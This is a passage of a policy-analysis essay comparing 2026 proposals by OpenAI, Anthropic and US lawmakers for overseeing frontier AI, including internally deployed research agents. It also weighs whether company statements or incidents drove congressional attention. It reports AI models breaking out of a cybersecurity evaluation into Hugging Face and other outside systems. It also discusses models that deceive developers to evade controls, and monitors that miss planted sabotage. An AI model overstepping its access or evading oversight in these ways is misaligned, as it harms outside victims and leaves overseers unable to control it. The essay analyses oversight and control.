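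Khan accepts there is a legitimate reason not to put a single government censor between a company and its customers. A published warning and the threat of a lawsuit may be enough for most risks, but they are much less useful against a catastrophe, because a lawsuit can't undo it.

Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic (2026) proposed stronger powers in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The rules would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An independent evaluator would examine the models and publish its own assessment.

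If the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, or the company hadn't arranged a proper evaluation, a government agency could fine the company or bar it from deploying further models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases the agency could restrict models already in use. Anthropic presented these powers as options for lawmakers, along with possible limits, such as requiring the agency to go to court or preventing it from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

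### What duties would begin before release?

OpenAI recognised that the government might not learn enough from evaluations at release, so it proposed that organisations certified by CAISI periodically assess the most capable developers. Early priorities would include progress towards RSI and "highly capable internal deployments". OpenAI did not specify how often the assessors would visit or what they would be allowed to see. Developers would also have to protect the weights of unreleased models and share their own measurements of RSI with CAISI.

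Under Anthropic's framework, a developer would publish a risk report at least every six months. The report would cover all the models the developer offers to outsiders and any "substantially riskier" models it deploys internally. The independent evaluator would get the unredacted report and access to the developer's most capable models.

Both plans would improve on California's and New York's laws, under which regulators can't independently check what companies tell them about internal use. But six months is a long time between reports. If a company used each new model internally for two months before releasing it, which fits METR's estimate of how far internal models are ahead of public ones, only about one model in three would be in purely internal use on a reporting date. Anthropic acknowledged that faster progress might call for more frequent reports.

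It is also unclear whether the agency in Anthropic's plan could stop internal use. Anthropic writes of models that a developer "deploys internally", so a power to prohibit deployment might cover them. Amodei's essay doesn't settle the matter, because he writes in one place of blocking a model's release and in another of blocking its deployment. Congress would have to resolve this in the law's definitions, or the companies and the agency would again argue over what "deploy" means.

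Amodei wanted to model AI regulation on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. This was his favourite comparison, and it would support a stricter rule than the one he proposed. An American manufacturer needs an FAA certificate to fly even a prototype, because a prototype can crash into people on the ground. An internal research agent with access to the company's servers and the internet can also harm people outside the company. If AI companies followed the same rule, they would need approval before internal use as well as before release.

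The July attack on Hugging Face is a useful test of the two June plans, because the models responsible were unreleased.

- OpenAI wanted companies to report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models". On the ordinary meaning of "deployed", its own models' attack would not have counted.
- Anthropic's definition isn't limited to deployed models, but it might not cover the attack either. Unless someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, an incident must involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

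In September Lehane proposed to fill part of this gap. Under his proposal, if a model broke into someone's systems during development or evaluation, the company would have to notify the victim promptly. Developers would also have to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour, which goes against what people intended. Lehane supported reporting other serious incidents to the federal government too, but OpenAI was still working out which ones.

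Lehane described another safeguard OpenAI had adopted for GPT-6 Astra, a mandatory alignment evaluation before broader internal deployment. The evaluation is much closer to a check on automated research than anything in the blueprint, but he didn't ask Congress to require it of every company.

| Proposal | Duties during purely internal use | Could anyone stop that use? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | Periodic outside assessments; RSI measurements for CAISI; security for unreleased weights | No |
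| Anthropic's framework, June | Six-monthly reports on substantially riskier models; independent evaluation; incident reports; security | Possibly, depending on what "deployment" means |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | None | Not yet; the signatories want tools that might make it possible |
| Lehane's post, September | Monitoring for misalignment; notice to victims of break-ins | No specific power, but he wants shared standards for when to slow or stop |

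### What would companies measure?

OpenAI's plan depends on tracking progress towards RSI, but there is no agreed way to measure it, and OpenAI has not used the term consistently. In June, OpenAI described RSI as AI development that is "itself accelerated by AI" and saw early signs of it. In September, Lehane wrote that AI was accelerating parts of OpenAI's research but that this was "not recursive self-improvement". A company could therefore report from the same facts that RSI had or hadn't begun, depending on which definition it used.

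Anthropic's category has a similar problem, because its framework covers automated research "in key domains" that could worsen the other three dangers but doesn't list the domains. A developer might argue that the category doesn't cover an agent that only makes training cheaper, even though cheaper training could produce a more dangerous model.

Khan warns that definitions of this kind can take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the definition of a reportable incident was still not settled. Until RSI is defined, a duty to monitor it could not bind anyone.

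The choice of measure largely determines what counts as dangerous. OpenAI wanted CAISI to develop the measures with frontier developers and others, and to use figures that the developers supply. Khan thinks some industry help is unavoidable, since most of the experts work at the companies, but wants CAISI to publish its methods, have them independently validated and keep the final say. Khan also asks why private assessors should do the work, since there are only about five frontier developers and the government might be able to assess them itself, faster and more independently.

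### Do the proposed rules suit the companies?

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules that would lock in its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. A company might also propose weak rules to avoid stronger ones, a suspicion that fits OpenAI's blueprint better.

OpenAI wanted Congress to build on state laws and then override them where they deal with the same frontier risks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Copying those laws nationally would require little change from OpenAI. OpenAI's blueprint calls the state requirements a foundation, but its list of minimum duties omits the regular summaries of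 risk from internal use that California requires.

Khan also sees a danger that California's duties might end before the federal ones work. Congress can override state laws in a single vote, but CAISI may need years to develop its tests and certify assessors. OpenAI wrote that a comprehensive federal framework should be in place first. But Congress could enact a framework long before an agency can run it, so Congress would need to make the override conditional on working tests.

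Other parts of the blueprint could also benefit OpenAI. In it, OpenAI asked for legal certainty so that developers can share safety information, which Khan reads as a request for protection from antitrust law. Sharing details of a cyberattack is fairly harmless, but the same protection could let rivals coordinate the timing of their model releases. The blueprint also barely covers privacy, fraud or discrimination, which many of the rules that AI companies face every day address.

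However, OpenAI also asked for annual audits, protection for whistleblowers and no blanket exemption from liability for severe harms, which suggests it was not simply trying to avoid regulation.

Lehane also answered the accusation that safety rules protect big companies. He wanted the rules to apply only to the few well-resourced laboratories at the frontier, and argued that public standards would reduce the concentration of power because these laboratories now largely set their own rules. The blueprint contains similar assurances, but Khan objects that a growing startup would still face a "tollbooth" when it reached the frontier, because it would have to pay for audits and evaluations. OpenAI did not specify where the threshold for the rules would be.

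The objection is much weaker against Anthropic's plan, which exempts smaller companies. The duties would apply only to companies that earn more than $500 million or spend more than $1 billion a year, and a newcomer of that size could afford an evaluator. The power to block models would apply to Anthropic too. Anthropic also asked Congress not to override state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as the toughest measures in its framework, which suggests it wasn't seeking lenient treatment.

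Anthropic could still benefit from its proposal. Export controls led to the suspension of its most advanced models in June, according to Fortune (2026). A law that requires consistent treatment and lets companies appeal quickly to the courts would protect both Anthropic and its competitors from arbitrary decisions.

The accusation of marketing is harder to test against these documents. Amodei denied that AI has a public relations problem and argued that people worry because the risks are real. His argument addresses colleagues in the industry who want him to sound more cheerful, but not critics who think that fear helps to sell AI. Khan asked what it would take to make OpenAI's blueprint work, leaving aside why the company wrote it. Lawmakers would do well to take the same approach, since a company's motives don't determine whether the rules it proposes are good.

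### Can a company ask for limits on its own goal?

OpenAI asked for national rules partly because AI was accelerating AI research, while it was itself trying to build an automated AI researcher. According to the employees, it didn't just stop because each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory.

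Suppose there are two AI companies, and each scores its possible outcomes from 1 to 4.

| | The rival races | The rival slows down |
|---|---|---|
| The company races | 2 | 4 |
| The company slows down | 1 | 3 |

A company does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and each gets a payoff of 2. If a law made both slow down, each would get 3. A company in this position can sincerely ask for the law and keep racing until it passes.

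This is a good answer to the charge of hypocrisy, but it excuses a company only from steps that would help its rivals. Letting outside assessors examine internal use, or publishing an agreed measure of automation, would put a company at far less of a disadvantage than halting research. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI now at Thinking Machines, wrote in his comment on the letter that he wanted AI companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Companies can also sometimes slow down alone, as OpenAI did when it paused some training after the Hugging Face attack.

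In June, OpenAI did not ask for limits on its goal, although the objection also assumes that it did. Even if Congress had enacted the blueprint the day OpenAI published it, and CAISI had been fully staffed, OpenAI could still have declared its intern finished on 6 September. Assessors might have told the government about the system, but nobody could have stopped the company from using it.

By September OpenAI had moved further. Lehane wanted governments to set shared standards for when development should slow or stop, and wrote that safety should take priority if a company could not meet them without slowing down. But he distinguished between automated researchers "that work under human supervision", which OpenAI wanted to build, and fully autonomous RSI, which he thought nobody at OpenAI should pursue until it was safe. The clearest limit he accepted therefore applied to fully autonomous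 RSI, which went beyond the March 2028 target.

OpenAI could make its request more credible by specifying a result that should legally require it to stop its own automated research. For example, it could accept a halt if outside assessors found that its monitoring missed more than a certain share of planted sabotage attempts.

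## Did the companies' statements bring about the attention, or did other events?

Other events brought about most of the attention. Many members of Congress took up advanced AI after an alarming model release in April 2026, a hacking incident in July and a researcher's resignation in September, and they cited these events when explaining why. OpenAI's target dates had hardly any visible effect. The employees' public letter did shape a bill on automated AI research, but it made a request and gave no date.

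### How subjects reach the agenda

In his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, the political scientist John Kingdon used interviews about health and transport policy in Washington to explain why officials suddenly take a subject seriously after ignoring it for years. He described three processes that run more or less separately. Officials come to see a condition as a problem, either because a regular measurement (an "indicator") is getting worse or because of a disaster. Specialists work out proposals, often years before anyone in power wants them. Elections, public opinion and organised interests make politicians more or less willing to act.

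A "policy window" opens when a problem, a proposal and favourable politics coincide. A sudden event often opens it, and it usually closes soon. Kingdon thought such events have the most effect when they confirm an existing worry.

People with a favourite proposal, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, wait for an opportunity to promote it and then present it as a solution to whatever problem has just come up. So a bill that appears days after a disaster may have been written before it happened.

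### Where does a target date fit?

A target date is a poor indicator in Kingdon's sense, because it gives a company's goal and doesn't measure anything. Anthropic's figure for the share of its code that Claude writes is much closer, because an official can compare it with last year's figure and see that something is changing.

A company's target date could also work as a deadline for Congress, though a weaker one than an expiring law. Some policy windows open on schedule, for instance when Congress has to renew a law that is about to expire, and those deadlines get attention because missing them has consequences. No programme loses its funding if Congress does nothing by March 2028, and OpenAI may not have its automated researcher by then.

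OpenAI's target dates are most useful as an admission of intent, which is how Helen Toner used the companies' goals in 2024. They help to answer people who think automated AI research is science fiction. That makes the subject respectable but not urgent, so the dates' influence would be slow and hard to see. Sponsors didn't cite the dates, which is good evidence that the dates didn't trigger their bills but weaker evidence that they had no effect at all.

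### The rival causes

By mid-April 2026 Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited it to selected customers because of its hacking abilities. At a House Oversight subcommittee roundtable on AI on 16 April, many members openly worried about the model, according to a news report in *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026). Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

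In June, President Trump issued an order on AI and cybersecurity. It was formally voluntary, but Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) judged that it went further than any earlier federal intervention in the industry. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most powerful models, which then went offline.

A series of incidents then became public. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own models as responsible on 21 July. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to systems at three outside organisations. Meta had disclosed a case of its own by mid-August, as Lieu (2026) noted in *AI is already too powerful*. On 4 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had also broken into a German website in May.

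Public warnings followed within days. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit the industry on 8 September and wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Several Anthropic employees publicly agreed. On 12 September, Dario Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace.

These warnings were also statements by people at the companies, so it matters which statements drew lawmakers' attention, as well as whether statements or other events did. A warning that AI may kill everyone could affect a lawmaker very differently from a plan to build an automated researcher by March 2028.

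### Four tests

The table shows whether each bill or letter followed its supposed cause, whether its authors cited that cause, whether its content matches the cause, and whether it would probably have happened anyway. It covers five cases, one of which has two possible causes.

| Policy act | Possible cause | Did it follow? | Did the authors cite it? | Does the content match? | Likely anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
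| California's SB 53, September 2025 | OpenAI's target dates | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Banks's letter, June 2026 | Anthropic's report on AI building AI | Apparently, by a day or so | Unclear | Yes | Probably |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Hugging Face incident | The introduction did, the draft didn't | Yes | Partly | Probably |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Export controls on Anthropic's models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
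| Banks's letter, August 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not in that form |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, August 2026 | Employees' letter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not in that form |

Timing is the easiest of these to check but the weakest evidence. On 4 June 2026, the day Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan unveiled a draft federal law on AI, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). The draft was 269 pages long, so nobody could have written it in response to a report published the same day. But it might have looked like a response if they had unveiled it a week later.

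In 2026, some company statements were likely to be followed soon after by activity in Congress just by coincidence. Members of Congress put out at least ten bills, drafts, letters and announcements on advanced AI between 13 May and 9 September. Based on their dates, a company that published something on a random day in that period would have had about a 40% chance of seeing at least one of them appear within a week.

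Lawmakers' citations of the companies' statements are better evidence than timing, although politicians also cite things to make a bill sound timely. When two possible causes came close together, comparing the content of each with what lawmakers addressed helps to separate them. The most important test is whether lawmakers would have paid attention without the statements. Nobody can test this directly, so the best substitute is to look at what the same lawmakers were doing before the statements were made.

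### SB 53 and the hearing of June 2025

OpenAI's dates can't have caused SB 53, because Governor Newsom signed it 29 days before OpenAI announced them. Anthropic submitted its forecast to the White House six months before the signing, but two months after Senator Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025. His earlier frontier AI bill dates from 2024. Legislators can amend a bill after introducing it, so Anthropic's forecast could have influenced the final text. The submission never mentioned internal use, however, so it is an unlikely source for the clauses on that subject.

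SB 53 also makes it harder to attribute any later law to OpenAI's target dates. New York's legislators amended the RAISE Act after OpenAI's announcement, but they copied much of the wording from California's law and could have done so even if OpenAI had never named a date.

Some members of Congress were already interested in advanced AI before October 2025. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* covered the House hearing on China at which Jack Clark testified, and found an awareness among members that "would have been unthinkable just months ago". Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said there that he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require such systems to be aligned with human values. Clark brought Anthropic's forecast to the same hearing, so it is more likely than OpenAI's dates to have had some influence. But in the remarks Transformer quotes, Krishnamoorthi's reason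 was that nobody should release AI until they know it is safe.

### Senator Banks's letters

Bloomberg Law reported Jim Banks's June letter on self-improving AI on 5 June, the day after Anthropic published its report. Going by the timing alone, the letter looks like a response to the report.

However, Banks had raised the subject three weeks earlier, in a letter of 13 May that he said Mythos had prompted (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight*, 2026). He described AI systems that outperform humans at making AI breakthroughs as potentially the most meaningful threshold anyone had articulated. He asked how the government could assess models for "automated AI research and development capabilities" and what it might need to know before a company deploys a model externally.

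Banks would probably have written the June letter even without Anthropic's report. Trump had issued his order that week, and Banks used the order to press a point he had already made. Anthropic's report may have encouraged him to write or affected what he emphasised, but he was interested in the subject before it came out.

The companies' statements may still have had some influence on the May letter. Banks wrote that companies were pursuing superintelligence and that the major ones believed it could pose significant risks. He was citing the companies' stated intentions, though he mentioned no target date. He also wrote that "America must reach this threshold before the PRC", a conclusion few of the policy researchers would have drawn, so a lawmaker can pay close attention to automated AI research because he wants more of it.

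Banks wrote again on 5 August, this time entirely about internal use (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026). He cited the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents and argued that testing AI before release is not enough, because a model can be a threat while only its developer is using it. He asked how the government could prepare for risks from internally deployed research agents.

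Banks also asked when companies expected that AI could substantially accelerate AI research. OpenAI had answered this publicly nine months earlier, in its target for the research intern. Banks may have known this and wanted the Treasury to get a fuller answer from every company. But if he had thought OpenAI's dates were important, he would probably have mentioned them here, since this was the most natural place to do so in any of his letters.

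The senator's letters of May and August come closest to a controlled comparison, because both addressed the same broad subject and OpenAI's dates were public each time. Only one of the six questions in the May letter dealt even partly with unreleased models, while the August letter was entirely about them. The main change in the intervening months was that such models had broken into other organisations' computers.

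### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI said its models had attacked Hugging Face. They cited the attack as one of two examples of the problems the bill addresses (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) also linked the bill to the attack.

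But the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is timestamped 1:07 p.m. on 13 July. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that this was three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and eight days before OpenAI identified its models. (The headline is mistaken, since the bill had only been drafted by then.) The incident gave the sponsors a strong reason to announce the bill that week, but it can't have been why they wrote it.

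Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security would require the largest AI companies to be able to stop a model, cut off its users or shut it down. Companies would have to report certain incidents within 15 days. After such an incident, the department could order a company to slow or shut down the model, and a company that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

The bill fits the Hugging Face incident poorly because it defines a "covered incident" as one that occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models broke out during a cybersecurity evaluation. The sponsors could reply that the evaluation no longer counted as a test once the models reached the open internet, and the bill does say that red-teaming takes place in a controlled environment. But it sets no such condition for "other structured testing", so OpenAI could have argued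 that it had nothing to report and that the department had no power to intervene.

The bill doesn't fit a concern with internal use either. It applies to companies that make "such technology" available to outsiders and earn at least $500 million a year from it. If "such technology" means a particular model, the bill exempts models that only staff use. It also doesn't mention automated AI research, so OpenAI's plan for an automated researcher almost certainly did not prompt it.

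The export controls of 12 June are a more likely cause of the attention. They came a month before the draft, and the sponsors cited them alongside the Hugging Face incident. Lieu later complained that Washington had "to improvise with a blunt trade instrument" and had no options between doing nothing and a complete shutdown. His bill would provide those options, from throttling a model to switching it off. Even so, the sponsors may have had the idea before June. Moran had already introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act late that month, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026), and reporting became part of the new bill.

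Lieu then acted much as Kingdon would expect of a policy entrepreneur, using new problems to argue for the same proposal. On 6 August he told CNBC that continuing hacks made the bill more urgent. A week later he added the disclosures by Anthropic and Meta to his argument. When Amodei published his essay in September, Lieu asked him on X to certify that Anthropic could turn off its models, as The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports.

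### A statement that did shape a bill

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act is the best evidence that statements from inside the companies mattered. Representatives Whitesides and Harrigan announced it a month after the employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, and Whitesides's office says the bill "responds directly" to that letter.

The sponsors also cited the Hugging Face incident, so it isn't obvious whether that or the companies' statements mattered more. A different bill, which cited the same incident, helps to separate their effects. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September. According to WLRN, it would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop ways of finding and controlling AI agents, including checks on who built them. One would expect lawmakers concerned about a break-in to propose such measures.

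The Whitesides–Harrigan bill assigns a centre within the same institute to measure how much AI contributes to building AI, a task that a break-in at Hugging Face would not naturally prompt. MeriTalk reports that Whitesides said in the press release that Washington was "essentially flying blind on how fast this handoff is happening", meaning the handover of AI development from people to machines. The employees' letter was about the same handover and probably explains why the bill deals with automated research, while the break-in helps to explain why two members of Congress wanted a bill that summer.

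The letter described much the same ambition as OpenAI's announcement but gave no dates. Lawmakers seem to have found the letter, in which a thousand employees asked for help, more persuasive than the chief executive's announcement of a goal.

The companies' leaders played a smaller and more unusual role in Ro Khanna's proposed ban. Amodei's essay gave Khanna an occasion to speak, but he used it to object that Amodei had failed to call for a ban on self-improving AI. He responded within hours, on 12 September, complaining that the essay "doesn't go nearly far enough", and announced his own bill 16 days later.

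### Was the hacking incident enough?

Congress did little about the July incident in August, which suggests that the incident did not open a policy window by itself. Senator Sanders and Representatives Casar and Trahan had called for hearings on the hack, and 20 representatives had signed a letter asking for open hearings. A congressional staff member told Irwin (2026) that the requests had vanished "into the August recess void". When Irwin's article, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, was published on 4 September, no committee seemed to be preparing a hearing.

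Irwin's explanation was bad timing. The Senate was away until 14 September, the House had just cancelled two weeks of its session so that members could campaign, and Congress had a budget and a war with Iran to deal with. On this view, the incident itself was alarming enough.

The calendar can't be the whole explanation, because there was a large response the next week, while most members were still away. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports that dozens of members, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action after Coxon's resignation. Reuters found the reaction broader than after earlier warnings by AI company staff, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. Those who reacted included lawmakers who seldom argue about AI.

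The two responses aren't quite comparable, since posting on X is much easier than holding a hearing. Solender thought federal lawmakers had only reached the "concepts of a plan" stage and their leaders showed little urgency. But the difference in who spoke up still needs explaining.

Part of the explanation may be that Coxon gave up his equity when he left Anthropic after four months, which makes it hard to accuse him of marketing the company's shares. He also spoke after two months of disclosures about misbehaving models, which made his warning easier to believe. According to Kingdon, sudden events usually work this way, so the incident may have mattered more in September than in August.

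The senior Democrat on one committee told Solender that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make "extreme predictions like that" usually lose credibility. If other members feel the same way, a company's forecast of Nobel-level AI by 2027 could make them take the subject less seriously. The same lawmaker still supported a special committee on AI, because it would save the member's own staff from learning about it.

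Many Democrats were already talking about regulating AI in 2027 if they won a majority. In the Senate, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were revising an AI bill they had first introduced in 2023, before OpenAI had announced any date and before any of the incidents. Reuters reported that Coxon's accusations put pressure on them to finish it. The kill switch bill also predated the problem that drew attention to it.

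### Did the targets work through the researchers?

Perhaps the companies' targets helped researchers make the case for oversight, and the incidents later won supporters for it. If so, OpenAI's dates could have influenced a lawmaker who had never heard of them.

The later part of this story is well supported. On 30 July Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, used the Hugging Face incident to ask for rules on "frontier internal capabilities, testing, and incidents". Toner had asked Congress for disclosure of internal use almost two years earlier, with little effect. The incidents prompted Banks's August letter, but he took his account of the problem from a report by the America First Policy Institute, which he quoted on the "undisclosed models" that only a company's staff know about.

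The earlier part is much weaker. Stix and colleagues had made nearly all of the case for legislation before OpenAI announced its dates, and later researchers mostly cited the dates in their introductions. The passage Banks quoted depends on companies having better models than the public, which would be true even if OpenAI had no target.

One good reason for caution is that companies also talk to lawmakers in private, which a press release wouldn't show. In June, Clark told Axios that Anthropic had always found it best to "socialize the concept" and give people a sense of what was coming. Fortune (2026) reported that the company also planned to convene policymakers and others to discuss recursive self-improvement.

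### A count that would help

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often members of Congress or the press mention automated AI research or recursive self-improvement. The closest substitute is *What Washington Says About AGI*, which estimates that roughly 20 members of Congress, about 4%, take the prospect of AGI seriously. It counts members by their views, not by how often they mention the topic, so it can't show when they became interested or what prompted their interest. It also finds that most members have China in mind when they discuss AI, which fits what Moran asked in 2025 and what Banks wrote in May.

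A useful count would cover speeches, hearings and press releases from early 2025, and count mentions of automated research separately from mentions of AI in general. A lasting rise in November 2025 would suggest that OpenAI's dates had more influence than is apparent from the citations. If mentions stayed flat until April 2026 and then jumped after Mythos, the July incidents and Coxon's resignation, the dates probably had very little influence.

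The count would have to be daily or weekly, because a monthly total would group too many events together. In the first week of June alone, Trump issued his order, Anthropic published its report, Obernolte and Trahan unveiled their draft, and news of Banks's letter broke.
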